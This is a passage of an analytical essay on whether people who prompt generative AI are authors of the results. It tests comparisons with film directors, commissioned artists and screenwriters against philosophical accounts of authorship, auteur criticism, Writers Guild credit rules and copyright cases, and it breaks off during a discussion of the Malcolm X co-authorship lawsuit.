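# Authorship of AI-assisted creative work: comparisons with directors, commissioning artists, ghostwriters, editors, curators and sommeliers

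## What a name on a work claims

When someone describes a story or picture to an AI system and the system produces it, people disagree about whether that person is the author. These systems are generative models, which turn an instruction, called a prompt, into text, images, sound or video. Much of the argument relies on comparisons. Reviewers treat a film as the director's even if the director didn't operate the camera or act in it. Some celebrated artists leave the carving or painting to assistants, and a ghostwriter may write a politician's memoir. Some people compare the person who writes the prompt to an editor, a curator or, less flatteringly, a sommelier, who knows a lot about wine but doesn't make it.

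Many authors already use generative AI. Shout Out UK's *Plot Twist Can Authors Survive the Age of Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 1,200 authors by BookBub, a book-promotion company, in which 45 per cent used it.

Suppose a writer wants a story of 10,000 words. She types a brief of 200 words, and a generative model returns 40 drafts. She picks one, rewrites 500 words of it, and publishes the result under her own name. This report tests each comparison below on this hypothetical case. The model produced 400,000 words, of which 390,000 went unused, and the writer chose 95 per cent of the words in the published story only by choosing the draft that contained them.

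"Author" here means the person or group that people credit as the source of a work. This definition leaves open what earns someone the title, which philosophers dispute.

### Five claims in one byline

A byline is the name under which a work appears, whether or not the person it names produced any of it. By putting a name there, a person may be claiming any of five things, and readers seldom stop to separate them:

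1. Skill: this person had the ability that the work displays.
2. Decisions: this person made the creative decisions.
3. Meaning: this is what this person means to say.
4. Responsibility: this person answers for the work, and complaints about it should go to them.
5. Ownership: the work belongs to this person, who may sell it or stop others from copying it.

Several of these appear together in *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), which describes author status as identifying a work's origin, allocating credit and blame, and providing the basis for ownership rights. Under Article 15 of the Berne Convention, an international copyright treaty, courts treat a person named on a work "in the usual manner" as its author, and let that person sue for infringement, unless someone proves otherwise. The writer in the example could rely on that presumption until someone produced the other 39 drafts.

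A name also works more like a brand. Cooley, in *Authored Intelligence*, draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that an author's name groups works together and guides how readers approach them. "Spielberg", "Austen" and "Nintendo" all do this, although Spielberg is a director in a highly collaborative medium, Austen was a novelist and Nintendo is a company. A single name tends to hide how many people took part, which is one reason the five claims are so easily mistaken for one.

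When a press secretary reads out a statement, the skill, the decisions and the responsibility behind it can belong to different people. In an example from *Participation* (Goodwin and Goodwin, 2004), the press secretary speaks, a speechwriter may have chosen the words, and society holds the head of state responsible for them. The distinction comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, whose *Forms of Talk* (1981) divides the ordinary notion of a speaker into an animator, who makes the sounds; an author, who selects the sentiments and the wording; and a principal, who is committed to what the words say. (Goffman's "author" is narrower than the sense given above.) The skill is the speechwriter's and the responsibility is the head of state's. Both may have made decisions, the head of state about the policy and the speechwriter about the phrasing. Everybody in the room knows the arrangement, so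 nobody feels cheated.

A signed birthday card makes a different set of claims. Someone chooses a card with a printed verse from a rack of 40 and signs it. That choice is the signer's only creative decision. The signature doesn't imply skill, and the rights in the verse stay with whoever already held them. Most people would be glad to get the card, though few would call the sender a poet. But the signer does claim to mean the verse, and will have to answer for it if it turns out to be insulting.

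Writers who use AI make similar distinctions. In the study behind *TombWriter* (2026), all five participants said that the stories they had produced with an AI system were theirs, and several added that a story can be one's own without being in one's own voice. One of them felt this difference so strongly that they hesitated to claim the text at all. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a professional writer distinguished owning the syntax and style from owning the content. The non-professionals in that study tended to feel that a draft was theirs as long as the system was expanding on their ideas, but several participants, professional or not, would not call a draft their own until they had spent a long time editing it.

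These reports of feeling ownership come from a handful of people, and they don't settle who holds legal title or what readers owe anyone. Some of the tests the writers proposed are also too generous. One participant in the *TombWriter* study asked, "If not for me, would this exist?" The writer of the 10,000-word story passes that test, but so does anyone who orders a wedding cake. A feeling of ownership also doesn't always come with credit. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) finds "ownership without credit" in creative work, and "responsibility without ownership" where reviewers use AI to assess academic papers.

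### Directing and executing

Most of the comparisons depend on a division of labour between directing and executing. Directing is deciding what a work will be like, through instruction, correction and approval. Executing is producing its words, images or sounds. A novelist working alone does both, often within the same sentence, while a film crew divides them among its members.

The skill claim doesn't always go with executing a work, or the decision claim with directing it. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, a January 2025 report from the U.S. Copyright Office, cites two American court cases that show this. In one, a printer preparing a set of maps for a customer brought them to a common scale, relettered the street names and marked the diving sites, all on the customer's detailed instructions. The court held that the customer was the author. In the other, a nonprofit organisation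 conceived a sculpture and commissioned an artist to make it. The Supreme Court found that the artist was an author, and an appeals court in the same dispute held that commissioning the work and supplying detailed suggestions did not amount to authorship.

Both customers gave instructions for someone else to execute, but the sculptor's instructions left more to decide. The printer only had to carry them out, whereas the sculptor also had to work out the design. An executor with that much room is making creative decisions, whatever the contract calls the job. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) argues that authorship cannot depend solely on who physically or technically carried out the work, and that we need to establish which activities merely enable a work to exist and which are judgments that shape it. The 200-word brief for the invented story plainly enabled the story to exist. How far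 it also shaped the story depends on what the model had to make up.

### From spelling correction to an untouched output

People use AI in creative work to very different extents. In the most limited uses, a program corrects spelling or removes a crowd from a film shot but leaves unchanged nearly every choice an audience would notice. Brainstorming goes a step further. A songwriter asks for song ideas, or a novelist for an outline, and then writes the work without copying the output. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks neither kind of use threatens copyright in the work, but it calls for closer analysis when the system makes expressive choices.

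With greater AI involvement, the model's output stays in the work. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) describes a research group that has a model restructure an introduction and tighten the prose of a paper whose argument and evidence are the group's own, and an artist who takes first concepts from an image generator, then paints over the prints and composites elements by hand. AI was more deeply involved in *Hypnocracy*, a book published under the name of an invented philosopher, Jianwei Xun. The Italian writer Andrea Colamedici, who actually created the book, generated some passages with ChatGPT and Claude, edited them and combined them with passages of his own. He said afterwards that nobody could clearly tell who had written what.

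At the far end, a person publishes AI output unedited, and the South African romance novelist Coral Hart comes close to this. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year* that Hart has produced about 370 novels since February 2025 and can now draft a whole book in one sequence. She uses ChatGPT for dialogue and Grok for sex scenes, and sells the books under more than ten pen names. Hart says she has received tens of thousands of hate messages, and Wilkins declines to call her an author. A figure like BookBub's 45 per cent can include both Hart and a novelist who once asked AI for a synonym.

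The common labels "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated" overlap across much of this range. A work is AI-assisted if a person used AI for part of the making. It is AI-generated if a generative model produced words, images or sounds in it, even if a person edited them later. The 10,000-word story is both, and lies well towards Hart's end of the range.

It can be hard to tell afterwards where a given work belongs. In *Nobody Did This*, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) point out that a person may have prompted, reviewed and accepted a text without having authorship that would survive questioning. They doubt that better records would solve this, because a complete log of the exchanges with a model might not show whether the person could defend the central framing if challenged, or whether that framing came from the person or the model, which the person may not remember either.

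A model contributes so much because a prompt leaves most of a work open, and the model cannot finish without filling the gaps. A language model builds text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes, from the prompt and the text so far, a probability for each piece that could come next, then draws one, adds it and repeats. The probabilities reflect patterns in the huge body of text it was trained on. If the brief doesn't say what the heroine's sister does for a living, and the story needs her to have a job, the model supplies one that is likely in a story of that sort. Many image models start instead from random noise and refine it, step by step, into a picture that fits the prompt. Chance enters both processes, so one brief can yield 40 different drafts, although some systems let the user fix a number, the seed, and get nearly the same result again. The U.S.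 Copyright Office tested this with a prompt for a picture of a cat with a pipe. The system followed some of the instructions and missed others, and IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the Office's report as saying that it also "filled in the gaps". The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists what the prompt had not specified: the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and expression, the clothes under its robe, and a human hand that did not belong in the picture.

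### How to test a comparison

Comparing the person who writes the prompt to a film director is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of such arguments. A familiar case resembles a new case in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the new case has that feature too, or one like it. Here, the director and the prompter both decide what a work should be like while someone or something else executes it. The director gets credit as an author, so by analogy the prompter should too.

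Conclusions drawn from resemblances are never certain, and adding more resemblances does not necessarily help. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they have inhabitants too.

English-speaking lawyers have long practice at drawing better comparisons. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. It did so because careless manufacture could foreseeably cause harm and the consumer had no chance to inspect the contents. In 1941 a court applied the same principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. But the principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able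 to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane is as much like a bottle of ginger beer as a lift is, but only the lift case shared the feature that had made the manufacturer liable, which was that the injured person had no chance to discover the danger.

The comparisons with AI can be tested the same way, with three questions. Is the shared feature what earns the credit in the familiar case? Is it present when a person uses a generative model? Which of the five byline claims would it support?

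Germani and Spitale observe that nobody labels a photograph "camera-generated" or a document "Microsoft-Word-generated". They argue that these tools have no intentions and bear no accountability, and that since the same is true of generative models, the human remains the author. Models and cameras do have this in common, but it is doubtful that a photographer earns credit because the camera has no intentions. When the US Supreme Court upheld copyright in photographs in 1884, it cited the photographer's work in posing the sitter, selecting and arranging the costume and draperies, and evoking the desired expression. A person who prompts a model may make choices of that kind, but in the case of the 10,000-word story the model supplied most of the equivalent details. Germani and Spitale acknowledge that generative tools differ from earlier ones in how much they suggest, but reply that a human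 still performs the decisive act, which for them includes selecting what to use and justifying it. Someone who accepts this reply will give the writer a good deal of credit for picking one draft out of 40, more than someone who has the birthday card in mind would.

On the third question, the camera comparison is most useful for the claim to responsibility. A model can't answer for a story, just as a camera can't answer for a photograph, so the writer who publishes the story has to. The comparison doesn't support the claim to skill, and it barely affects the claim to have made the creative decisions. Going further, with this or any of the other comparisons, requires a view of what makes someone an author.

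## Philosophers' accounts of who counts as an author

Philosophers of art who ask what makes someone an author have mostly had films, prints and comics in mind, because dozens of people may work on one of these while audiences credit only one or two. Trogdon (2024), in *Complete Artworks without Authors*, offers a template that fits several of their answers. On this template a person becomes an author through an intention, and a full account of authorship has to answer three questions about it:

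1. Content: what does the author intend?
2. Role: what does the intention do in the making of the work?
3. Relation: how does the author have to be connected to the intention?

The intention must be to make a work of a particular kind, such as a film or a poem, because a vague wish to make some art is not enough. The intention's role in making the work matters because people can intend to write a novel for years without writing one. A person's relation to the intention matters mainly when groups are involved. Some philosophers think that a group can intend something that none of its members intends individually. If so, it matters whether belonging to the group is enough to give a member the relation to the intention that authorship requires.

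Intention plays much the same role in each of the accounts below. It has to contribute to the work in a way that makes the person ultimately responsible for it, at least in part. A technician who prints an edition for an artist intends, for instance, to keep the ink even, but does so on the artist's behalf, so the explanation of why the print is as it is goes back through the technician and ends with the artist. Responsibility in this sense has little to do with answering complaints, and a person can have it for a work they don't endorse. Of the five things that people claim with a byline, it comes nearest to having made the decisions.

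### Livingston: intending a work with certain qualities

Livingston (2005), in *Art and Intention*, defines an author in general as an agent who intentionally makes an utterance, intending, among other things, to express or communicate something. The definition is deliberately broad, so anyone who leaves a dull message on a colleague's answering machine is its author. An author doesn't have to be original either. Livingston calls Coleridge the author of *Biographia Literaria*, although about a quarter of it consists of translations that Coleridge didn't acknowledge. But someone learning to type can fill pages with sentences and author nothing, because she isn't expressing anything by them. The same is true of a parrot and, Livingston adds, of a computer, if computers literally have no attitudes such as beliefs and intentions, even when people find meaning in what appears on the screen.

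Livingston defines authorship slightly differently for art, because an elegant pattern may not express anybody's attitude. He replaces expression with the intentional making of a work that has artistically relevant qualities. He admits that he has no sharp way of telling which qualities those are, but typical ones are aesthetic value, skill in handling a medium and the expression of attitudes. In Trogdon's version of the account, the author is the person who intends to make a film or story with certain qualities of this sort, and who is ultimately responsible for the result because of that intention.

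The intention can be sketchy and can change along the way, so a 200-word brief for a story is easily detailed enough. It is harder to settle whether the finished story has its qualities because of the brief. Livingston opens his book with a legend about the Greek painter Apelles, who failed to paint the lather on a horse's mouth, threw his sponge at the picture in frustration, and found that the splash made a fine likeness of lather. Livingston doubts that this would have consoled Apelles, who had set out to paint the lather skilfully and couldn't take pride in an accident. A painter who had learned to make lather by splashing could take pride in the result.

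The writer who picks one draft out of 40 is somewhere between these two painters. She asked for 40 because she expected at least one to be good, so she showed more foresight than Apelles. But if the draft ends with a fine scene that she neither asked for nor expected, her position for that scene is close to Apelles's.

Livingston tries his account on nine cases, and the writer's case falls between two of them. In one, an artist called Andy gives young employees detailed descriptions of a series of silk-screen pictures, supervises their work, keeps the prints he likes and throws out the rest. Andy never touches the materials, but Livingston counts him as the sole author because he has control throughout and the employees introduce nothing of artistic significance. In the other, a lazy student pays someone to write an essay and supplies only the topic. Livingston says the student has had an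 essay made but has not authored one. The writer discarded 39 drafts much as Andy discarded the prints he didn't like, and her brief contained more than a topic. But the model, unlike Andy's employees, supplied a great deal of artistic significance. Unlike the student, she took part in the writing, but only in a twentieth of it.

A person can be the author of a result that surprises her. In performances by Vanessa Beecroft, 45 women stood in a gallery wearing only black boots, under instructions not to move abruptly, speak or make contact with the audience. Beecroft couldn't foresee what they would do within those rules, and had accepted this. Livingston still regards her as the primary artist because the overall scheme was hers. Whether a 200-word prompt amounts to an overall scheme for a 10,000-word text depends on what the prompt contains.

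The answer also depends on how much creative help an author can take, and Livingston wavers on this. In one of his cases, a composer named George writes a two-part piano score that a talented friend then orchestrates. Livingston first finds a significant degree of co-authorship, but three pages later denies that the two are joint authors, because George had the final say. The reviewer of Livingston's *Art and Intention* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* complains of "confusing signals". If the friend does count as an author, authorship depends on more than control, and part of the credit for a work depends on the quality of what the helper adds.

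### Bacharach and Tollefsen: joint commitment

When several people write something together, Livingston calls them joint authors only if each intends to contribute, their plans fit together, and they believe this of one another. They needn't agree about much else, so two rivals can be joint authors of a book in which each tries to refute the other's chapters.

Bacharach and Tollefsen (2010), in *We Did It*, think that this approach, and a related one by C. Paul Sellors, can't handle the variety of collaborations in contemporary art, and that Berys Gaut, who holds that films have multiple authors, counts too many people as authors. Their alternative relies on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of a joint commitment. Two people walking together, in Gilbert's sense, have committed themselves to walking "as a body", which means acting so that they resemble a single walker. Neither needs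 a separate personal intention to take the walk, but each must be committed to doing it with the other. In Bacharach and Tollefsen's view, this kind of commitment distinguishes coauthors from mere contributors.

Bacharach and Tollefsen offered only a necessary condition for coauthorship, which Trogdon develops into a full account. On Trogdon's account, an author either intends to make a work through certain substantive processes or procedures, or belongs to a group that intends to do so. A process is substantive if it goes beyond the minimum for a work of that kind. Using paint isn't substantive for a painting, because everyone who makes a painting intends to use paint, but squeezing the paint onto the canvas straight from the tube is.

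The writer can't form a group with the model unless a model can commit itself to a project, so she has to qualify through her own intention. She does much more than the minimum for making a story when she gets 40 drafts from a generative model, chooses one and revises it. Her authorship then depends entirely on whether her intention makes her ultimately responsible for the story, and Trogdon concedes that this part of the template may need more detail.

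### Mag Uidhir: author of a work as something

Mag Uidhir (2010), in *Minimal authorship (of sorts)*, thinks that the confusion starts when people ask who is the author of a work and leave it at that. They should ask who is its author as a poem, or as a film. He proposes that A is an author of a work w, as an F, if and only if A bears direct responsibility, at least in part, for w being an F. Here F stands for a kind of work, and the definition unfolds in steps:

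1. A work is an F if it has a certain set of features. For a poem, these are whatever features make something a poem.
2. A is an author of the work as an F if A is directly responsible, at least in part, for its having those features.
3. A is directly responsible, at least in part, if A's intentions "figure substantively" in the work's having at least one of them. "Substantively" means, at the least, that the connection is neither trivial nor accidental.

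An author must also be responsible for the particular way the work comes to be an F (a poem, for example). Deciding that there will be a poem doesn't make someone the author of the resulting poem.

The words "as an F" matter because one object can fall under several descriptions. Marcel Duchamp's *Bottle Rack* (1914) is a sculpture that consists of a manufactured bottle rack. Duchamp had no part in designing the rack, and its designer had no part in making a sculpture out of it. There is no good answer to who authored the thing on display until someone specifies whether the question concerns the rack or the sculpture. Similarly, a person who hangs 40 AI-generated pictures in a careful order may be the author of the arrangement without being the author of any of the pictures.

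Mag Uidhir uses this definition to explain two ways in which many people can produce a work that has only one author: appropriation and commission. Roy Lichtenstein's painting *Image Duplicator* (1963) can illustrate both. Lichtenstein took its image from a panel that Jack Kirby had drawn for an X-Men comic. This is appropriation, because Kirby's intentions play no part in the painting's being the painting it is, and he bears no direct or indirect responsibility for it. Mag Uidhir also imagines that Lichtenstein had his graduate students do the physical painting. This would be commission, because the students' intentions would play a part only as proxies for Lichtenstein's, which makes the students indirectly responsible. Lichtenstein would be the sole author in both cases.

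The amount of work the students do makes no difference, just as printers who labour over an 80-colour silk-screen for an artist don't become its authors. They don't even need to understand what they are working on. Mag Uidhir mentions the singer Frankie Laine, who recorded the theme song for *Blazing Saddles* without anyone telling him the film was a comedy. He sang it sincerely, which made it funnier.

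The 10,000-word story fits neither category well. The drafts didn't exist until the writer asked for them, so she didn't appropriate them as Lichtenstein appropriated Kirby's panel. But if the model has no intentions, it has none that could serve as a proxy for hers. The comparison with a commission also has a deeper problem. A student who fills in dots is carrying out a decision that Lichtenstein has already made, but the model isn't carrying out any decision of the writer's when it gives the heroine's sister a job that the brief never mentioned.

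She still qualifies under the third step of the definition, because her brief shaped at least one of the features that make this text a story, perhaps its plot or its characters, and did so neither trivially nor by accident. She is therefore an author of it as a story, "at least in part". The prose is mostly not hers, apart from the 500 words she rewrote.

Trogdon doubts that a work can be partly authored, and reads Mag Uidhir's account more strictly, so that someone must have intended every feature that makes the work an F. But part of being a comic is not being a piece of a slightly longer comic, much as the part of a house that leaves out one window isn't a second house, and hardly any comic artist forms an intention about that. Trogdon concludes that on Mag Uidhir's account most comics, and probably most works of art, have no author. This odd result looks like a good reason to keep to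 Mag Uidhir's own wording, on which someone need only have intended "at least one" of the features. That means accepting partial authorship, but this is a natural description of a story in which one person decided some things and nobody decided the rest.

### Works with no author

All of these philosophers except perhaps Bacharach and Tollefsen allow that a finished work may have no author. Livingston's example is a "traffic jam" film, in which warring producers hire and fire a succession of film-makers, who ignore or undo one another's work until the money runs out and someone patches together what there is. Like a traffic jam, the film results from many people's deliberate actions, though nobody intended it to turn out as it did.

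Trogdon's real candidate is *Casino Royale* (1967), a James Bond spoof with seven directors and twelve screenwriters, including those without a credit. The directors shot separate episodes at three British studios and were told not to communicate with each other. Almost nobody except the producer, Charles Feldman, saw a complete script, and it kept changing. Well into filming, Val Guest, one of the directors, took on shooting sequences to link the episodes. Feldman later said that he had lost control.

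Trogdon considers several people who might still be the author. If Feldman were ultimately responsible for the film just because he organised the work, producers in general would be authors of their films, and Trogdon thinks they plainly aren't. The editors cut the footage to about three hours and then to about two, but counting them would make an author of every editor who contributes substantially. The case against the directors rests on conjecture that they wanted only to fulfil their contracts and keep their reputations intact. Trogdon says the film "may very well" lack an author, and claims with more confidence only that a film made in this way could lack one.

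The second example is a comic, "The Ski-Trail Murder", from a 1948 issue of *Boy Comics*. American comics studios of the period worked as assembly lines. A writer supplied a basic idea, a penciller drew the pages, an inker went over them, a letterer added the speech balloons and a colourist marked up the colours. Editors might cut panels or whole plots at any stage. "The Ski-Trail Murder" combines a romance, a western and an FBI drug bust in three and a half pages. Trogdon suspects that nobody involved intended it to have any particular artistic qualities, in which case it has no author on Livingston's account.

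There is little evidence that the contributors lacked suitable intentions. A writer who set a western on a ski slope may well have been trying to amuse someone, and the surviving credits don't record what the writer intended. Trogdon grants that the contributors may have had suitable intentions and argues instead that the studio could have produced comics without such intentions, which is hard to deny.

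Bacharach and Tollefsen reply that traffic jam films do have authors, as Trogdon acknowledges. Joint commitment would help their case. If a group can be committed to making a film although no member has a personal intention covering the whole of it, the fact that no director of *Casino Royale* had such an intention doesn't show that the film lacks authors. Trogdon answers that the directors may never have made the commitment either, because agreeing to shoot some scenes for a fee isn't the same as committing to make a film with six other people. The dispute then depends on what the directors thought they were agreeing to.

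Corsa (2019), in *LaBeouf, Rönkkö & Turner, Digital Remix, and Group Authorship*, goes further by arguing that a group can itself be an author, with mental properties that none of its members has. His examples are remixes that YouTube users made from a film by three artists. If he is right, the people who made *Casino Royale* might have intended as a group what none of them intended alone. Trogdon rejects a similar proposal about comics.

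Authorless works also raise the question of who finishes them. A work seems to be finished when its author decides to stop, yet critics treat *Casino Royale* as a finished film even though it had no author. Trogdon leaves this puzzle open. The writer of the story did decide to stop, but this doesn't prove that she is its author. On the usual view, a technician doesn't finish a print by thinking that it is done, and an artist's decision to stop counts because the artist is already the author.

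On Livingston's account, her story has a stronger case for having an author than *Casino Royale* does. The film went wrong because too many people had plans and nobody coordinated them, as in a traffic jam. The story has a single plan by one person, though that plan covers only part of the work.

### Where the accounts divide over the story

The accounts differ more clearly if the writer typed only "write a story", collected 40 drafts and published the one she liked best unchanged. She had no particular artistic qualities in mind when she asked, so on Livingston's account the best case for her authorship is that choosing counts as making, and he does allow joint authors to "generate or select" their text. On the account that Trogdon draws from Bacharach and Tollefsen, she still has the right sort of intention, since collecting 40 drafts and choosing among them is as substantive a procedure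 as before. On Mag Uidhir's account, she decided that there would be a story but hardly anything about how it would be one, so she isn't its author as a story unless her choice makes up for that. If she had chosen 12 of the drafts and put them in order, she could be the author of the result as an anthology.

All three accounts hold that producing the words or images isn't enough to make someone an author, as Lichtenstein's imagined students show. Causing the work to exist isn't enough either. The lazy student's essay would not exist without his money, and *Casino Royale* would not exist without Feldman. Mag Uidhir criticises the philosopher Risto Hilpinen for treating authorship as a matter of bringing things into existence, because that would make everyone who helps to produce a work an author of some kind.

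The writer in the original example both caused the story to exist and wrote 500 of its words. If she is the author of the whole story, it is because of how her brief and her choice of draft shaped the other 9,500 words.

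## Film directors, live-action and animated

A film director decides how a script becomes a film, including how the actors play a scene, where the camera goes and which take is good enough. How closely a person who prompts a model resembles a director depends on how directors make those decisions, which is easier to see on one film set than in general.

### One scene, from script to final cut

Tuusa (2025), in *A Complex Body of Filmmakers*, observed the shooting of two European independent features, including Jon Blåhed's *Raptures* (2025). In scene 33, a woman called Rakel sits in bed reading in the main room of a farmhouse in the evening.

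Blåhed wrote the script himself. While he was finishing it in the north of Sweden, where the film is set, he invited the director of photography, Mimmo, to join him. They scouted locations and talked about how the film should look. Before the shoot they drew up a shot breakdown, which laid out the positions and movements of the camera and the actors for each scene. Blåhed and Mimmo had therefore already made many of the decisions about the picture when the crew gathered around a studio replica of the farmhouse interior.

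On the day, three people worked the camera. Mimmo looked through the viewfinder and framed the shot. The key grip, Otto, pushed the dolly that carried her and the camera, so his movements affected the framing too. The focus puller, Elina, stood further off with a small monitor and turned a dial to choose which part of the image would be sharp. Blåhed operated none of this equipment and was open about not really knowing how.

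Blåhed exercised his authority in smaller ways. The day before, Elina had asked whether she should follow an actor's movement with the focus. He looked at a monitor, said it looked good and asked her to do it. Elina supplied the idea and the skill, and he made the decision in only a few seconds. After shooting, a director in his position usually has "final cut", the right to decide which version of the film the public sees.

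Some of the other decisions are hard to attribute. The crew shot most scenes of *Raptures* in the customary way, with wide shots, medium shots and close-ups of the main characters. Editors and camera crews expect these shots. Blåhed and Mimmo could have departed from the custom, but scene 33 would probably have looked fairly similar under another director.

Crew members also decide things without asking anyone. Tuusa's other film was Mikko Mäkelä's *Sebastian* (2024), about a young writer called Max. During one scene the standby art director, Martin, was watching the camera feed on a tablet and noticed a pile of books by Bret Easton Ellis on Max's table. Max had been due to interview Ellis for a magazine, but the magazine had just given the interview to someone else. Martin reasoned that Max wouldn't want the reminder, so he changed the books. The script supervisor, Cristin, checked the script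 and agreed with him.

When Tuusa asked Cristin whether the crew were authors of the film, he dismissed the idea. "It's meant to be someone else's art," he told her. He said crew members feel strong ownership of their own part of the job, but he distinguished this from authorship. Blåhed similarly said that the film comes from him but goes through all these people, and that it would have turned out differently with others.

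Tuusa concludes that a "body of filmmakers" makes a film, but that the director has enough control over the whole to count as its author. She says a director of photography who plans the film with the director, as Mimmo did, may be a co-author. She chose the two films because she expected to find a strong author behind them, and both directors had written their own scripts. On a film where the studio chooses the script and controls the editing, the director decides much less.

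### The auteur and the critics

The idea that a director is a film's author (*auteur* in French) owes much to French critics who wrote for the magazine *Cahiers du Cinéma* in the 1950s. In *A Certain Tendency of the French Cinema*, Truffaut (1954) attacked the prestigious literary adaptations that represented France at festivals, calling them scriptwriters' films. His main targets were Jean Aurenche and Pierre Bost, who replaced any scene in a novel that they considered unfilmable with an "equivalent" of their own. Aurenche had done this to a confessional scene in Georges Bernanos's *Diary of a Country Priest*. Robert Bresson later filmed the original scene, and Truffaut thought it wonderful.

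According to Truffaut, screenwriters like Aurenche and Bost believed that the film already existed when they handed in the script, and that the director merely chose the framing. He preferred Bresson, Jean Renoir, Jean Cocteau, Jacques Tati and a few others, who often wrote their own dialogue and sometimes invented the stories. Someone who writes a script, hands it to a video model and accepts whatever comes back has more in common with Aurenche and Bost than with Bresson.

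The American critic Andrew Sarris took up the idea in *Film Culture* (1962) and defended it mainly as a way of writing film history. He argued that a critic who groups films by director can rescue individual achievements from anonymity. He accepted exceptions, such as Marlon Brando's *One-Eyed Jacks*. It seemed to him to have no real direction, but he still found it more entertaining than many films that had it.

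Sarris judged directors by three standards: technical competence, a distinguishable personality, and an "interior meaning" that comes from the tension between the director's personality and the material. He had Hollywood directors in mind, many of whom worked on whatever script the studio gave them. If a dozen films by one director share the same preoccupations, and each script had a different writer, the director is the most likely source.

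Pauline Kael replied to each of the three standards in *Circles and Squares* (1963). On the first, she doubted that Michelangelo Antonioni could handle a routine assignment, yet she thought his *L'Avventura* was the work of a great director. On the second, she argued that a skunk's smell is not better than a rose's just because it is more distinguishable. She thought the third rewarded directors who took any script that came along and squeezed bits of style into it, at the expense of those who shaped the whole film.

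Most of Kael's criticism of Sarris concerns whether a recognisable director makes a film good, and he could be wrong about that but right about who made the decisions. Her remarks about Hollywood are a stronger objection. She found the roles of executives, producers, writers and editors there "confused and inextricable", and the director sometimes little more than a stage manager. She suspected that Otto Preminger's films had a consistent look partly because he kept using the same actors. If so, a recurring trait in a director's films doesn't always come from the director.

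In *The Auteur Theory Revisited* (1977), Sarris complained of misinformation about the theory associated with his name. Tuusa quotes a line from the essay in which Sarris says auteurism is less about how people make films than about how they explain and evaluate them. That is a large concession, because it means critics can't use the theory to determine who decided what on a particular film.

Recurring traits are even harder to trace to someone who uses a generative model. If all of a writer's stories open with the weather, the habit may be hers or the model's. If it is the model's, many other users' stories will open the same way. She could check by switching to another model and seeing which of her habits remain. Directors go through a similar test whenever they change crews.

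Truffaut and Kael disagreed about much else, but both thought that directors who write their own films are best placed to express themselves. On either view, a director who only gives instructions has a weaker claim to authorship.

### Several authors

Philosophers have objected to the idea of the auteur for a different reason, that it credits each film to a single author. Gaut (2010) argues in *Cinematic authorship* that every traditional film with more than one person in the key production roles has more than one author. On this view, Blåhed would share the authorship of *Raptures* with Mimmo, and probably with others, however firmly he was in charge.

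Gaut extends the claim to digital films and then to interactive ones, in which viewers affect what happens. He says that viewers co-author the instances of an interactive work, meaning the particular versions that result from their choices, but not the work itself. A person typing requests into a generative model is in a somewhat similar position, since the output depends on her choices within a range that other people built. If the parallel holds, the writer in the running example is a co-author of her story. It is less clear who the other co-authors are, because the engineers who trained the model had never heard of her heroine.

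If a film can have several authors, there must be a way to decide which contributors count. In *Film Authorship and Film Copyright in Europe*, a 2015 conference talk, Sellors uses the philosopher John Searle's idea of collective intention, which takes the form "we intend to do this" and doesn't reduce to separate intentions of the form "I intend to do my bit". For Sellors, authoring a film means constructing its meaning, so its authors are the people who share a collective intention to do that, a smaller group than everyone who worked on it.

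Presumably Blåhed and Mimmo would belong to the smaller group and Otto, who pushed the dolly, would not. Martin is harder to place. He chose to change the books on Max's table, which reveal something about Max, but if he thinks of his job as Cristin does, he was helping to carry out someone else's intention.

Sellors also distinguishes the author from the auteur. An auteur is a film artist, but every film, even a bad one, needs an account of who authored it. European laws have differed on this, so the same film could have different authors depending on the country. Under a French act of 1957, the director shares authorship with the composer and the writers of the scenario, adaptation and dialogue. Polish law has been similar since 1994 but also includes the cinematographer. British law from 1956 gave all the rights in a film to its producer.

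### How guilds and courts settle film credit

American screenwriters have their own procedure. Hollywood studios often hire one writer after another to work on a script, and the Writers Guild of America, their union, decides whose names go on the film if the writers can't agree among themselves. Under the rules in WGA East's *Screen Credits Manual*, three members of the guild, who remain anonymous, read all the drafts and judge how much each writer contributed to the final shooting script. These are the shares that a writer needs for a screenplay credit:

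| Writer | Original screenplay | Script based on a novel or other source |
|---|---|---|
| First writer | more than 33% | more than 33% |
| Later writer | 50% | more than 33% |
| Later writer who is also a director or producer | more than 50% | more than 33% |

The percentages are approximate. The arbiters don't count lines, because a few changed lines may matter more than many. They weigh the dramatic construction, original scenes, characters and dialogue, and must ignore which draft they liked best. Normally no more than two writers, or two teams of writers, can share the credit. Directors and producers face the higher bar on original scripts, and arbitration is automatic when one of them is proposed for a writing credit alongside other writers. The guild presumably worries that people who run a production will be tempted to add their own names.

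If a human screenwriter had done the model's part of the 10,000-word story, rewriting 500 of the words would normally leave the writer who gave the brief well short of a 33 per cent contribution, though arbiters might be more generous if those words transformed the ending. But the guild also has a separate "Story by" credit for the basic narrative, idea, theme or outline, which would fit her part rather well if her brief contained a plot.

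Since 2022 the guild has also had a credit for writers who don't qualify for a writing credit. WGA East's *Additional Literary Material Credit* explains that their names may appear in the end credits, if the studio agrees, and that this "is not an authorship credit". A writer with this credit may say that she worked on the film, but not that she wrote it.

Judges have drawn a similar distinction. *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, concerned Spike Lee's film *Malcolm X*. Its star, Denzel Washington, had asked Jefri Aalmuhammed, who knew a great deal about Malcolm X and Islam, to help him prepare. According to his evidence, Aalmuhammed also revised the script, wrote at least two new scenes, directed actors on the set, translated Arabic for the subtitles and helped with the editing. The film credited him, far down the list, as "Islamic Technical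 Consultant". He sued for recognition as a co-author and co-owner.

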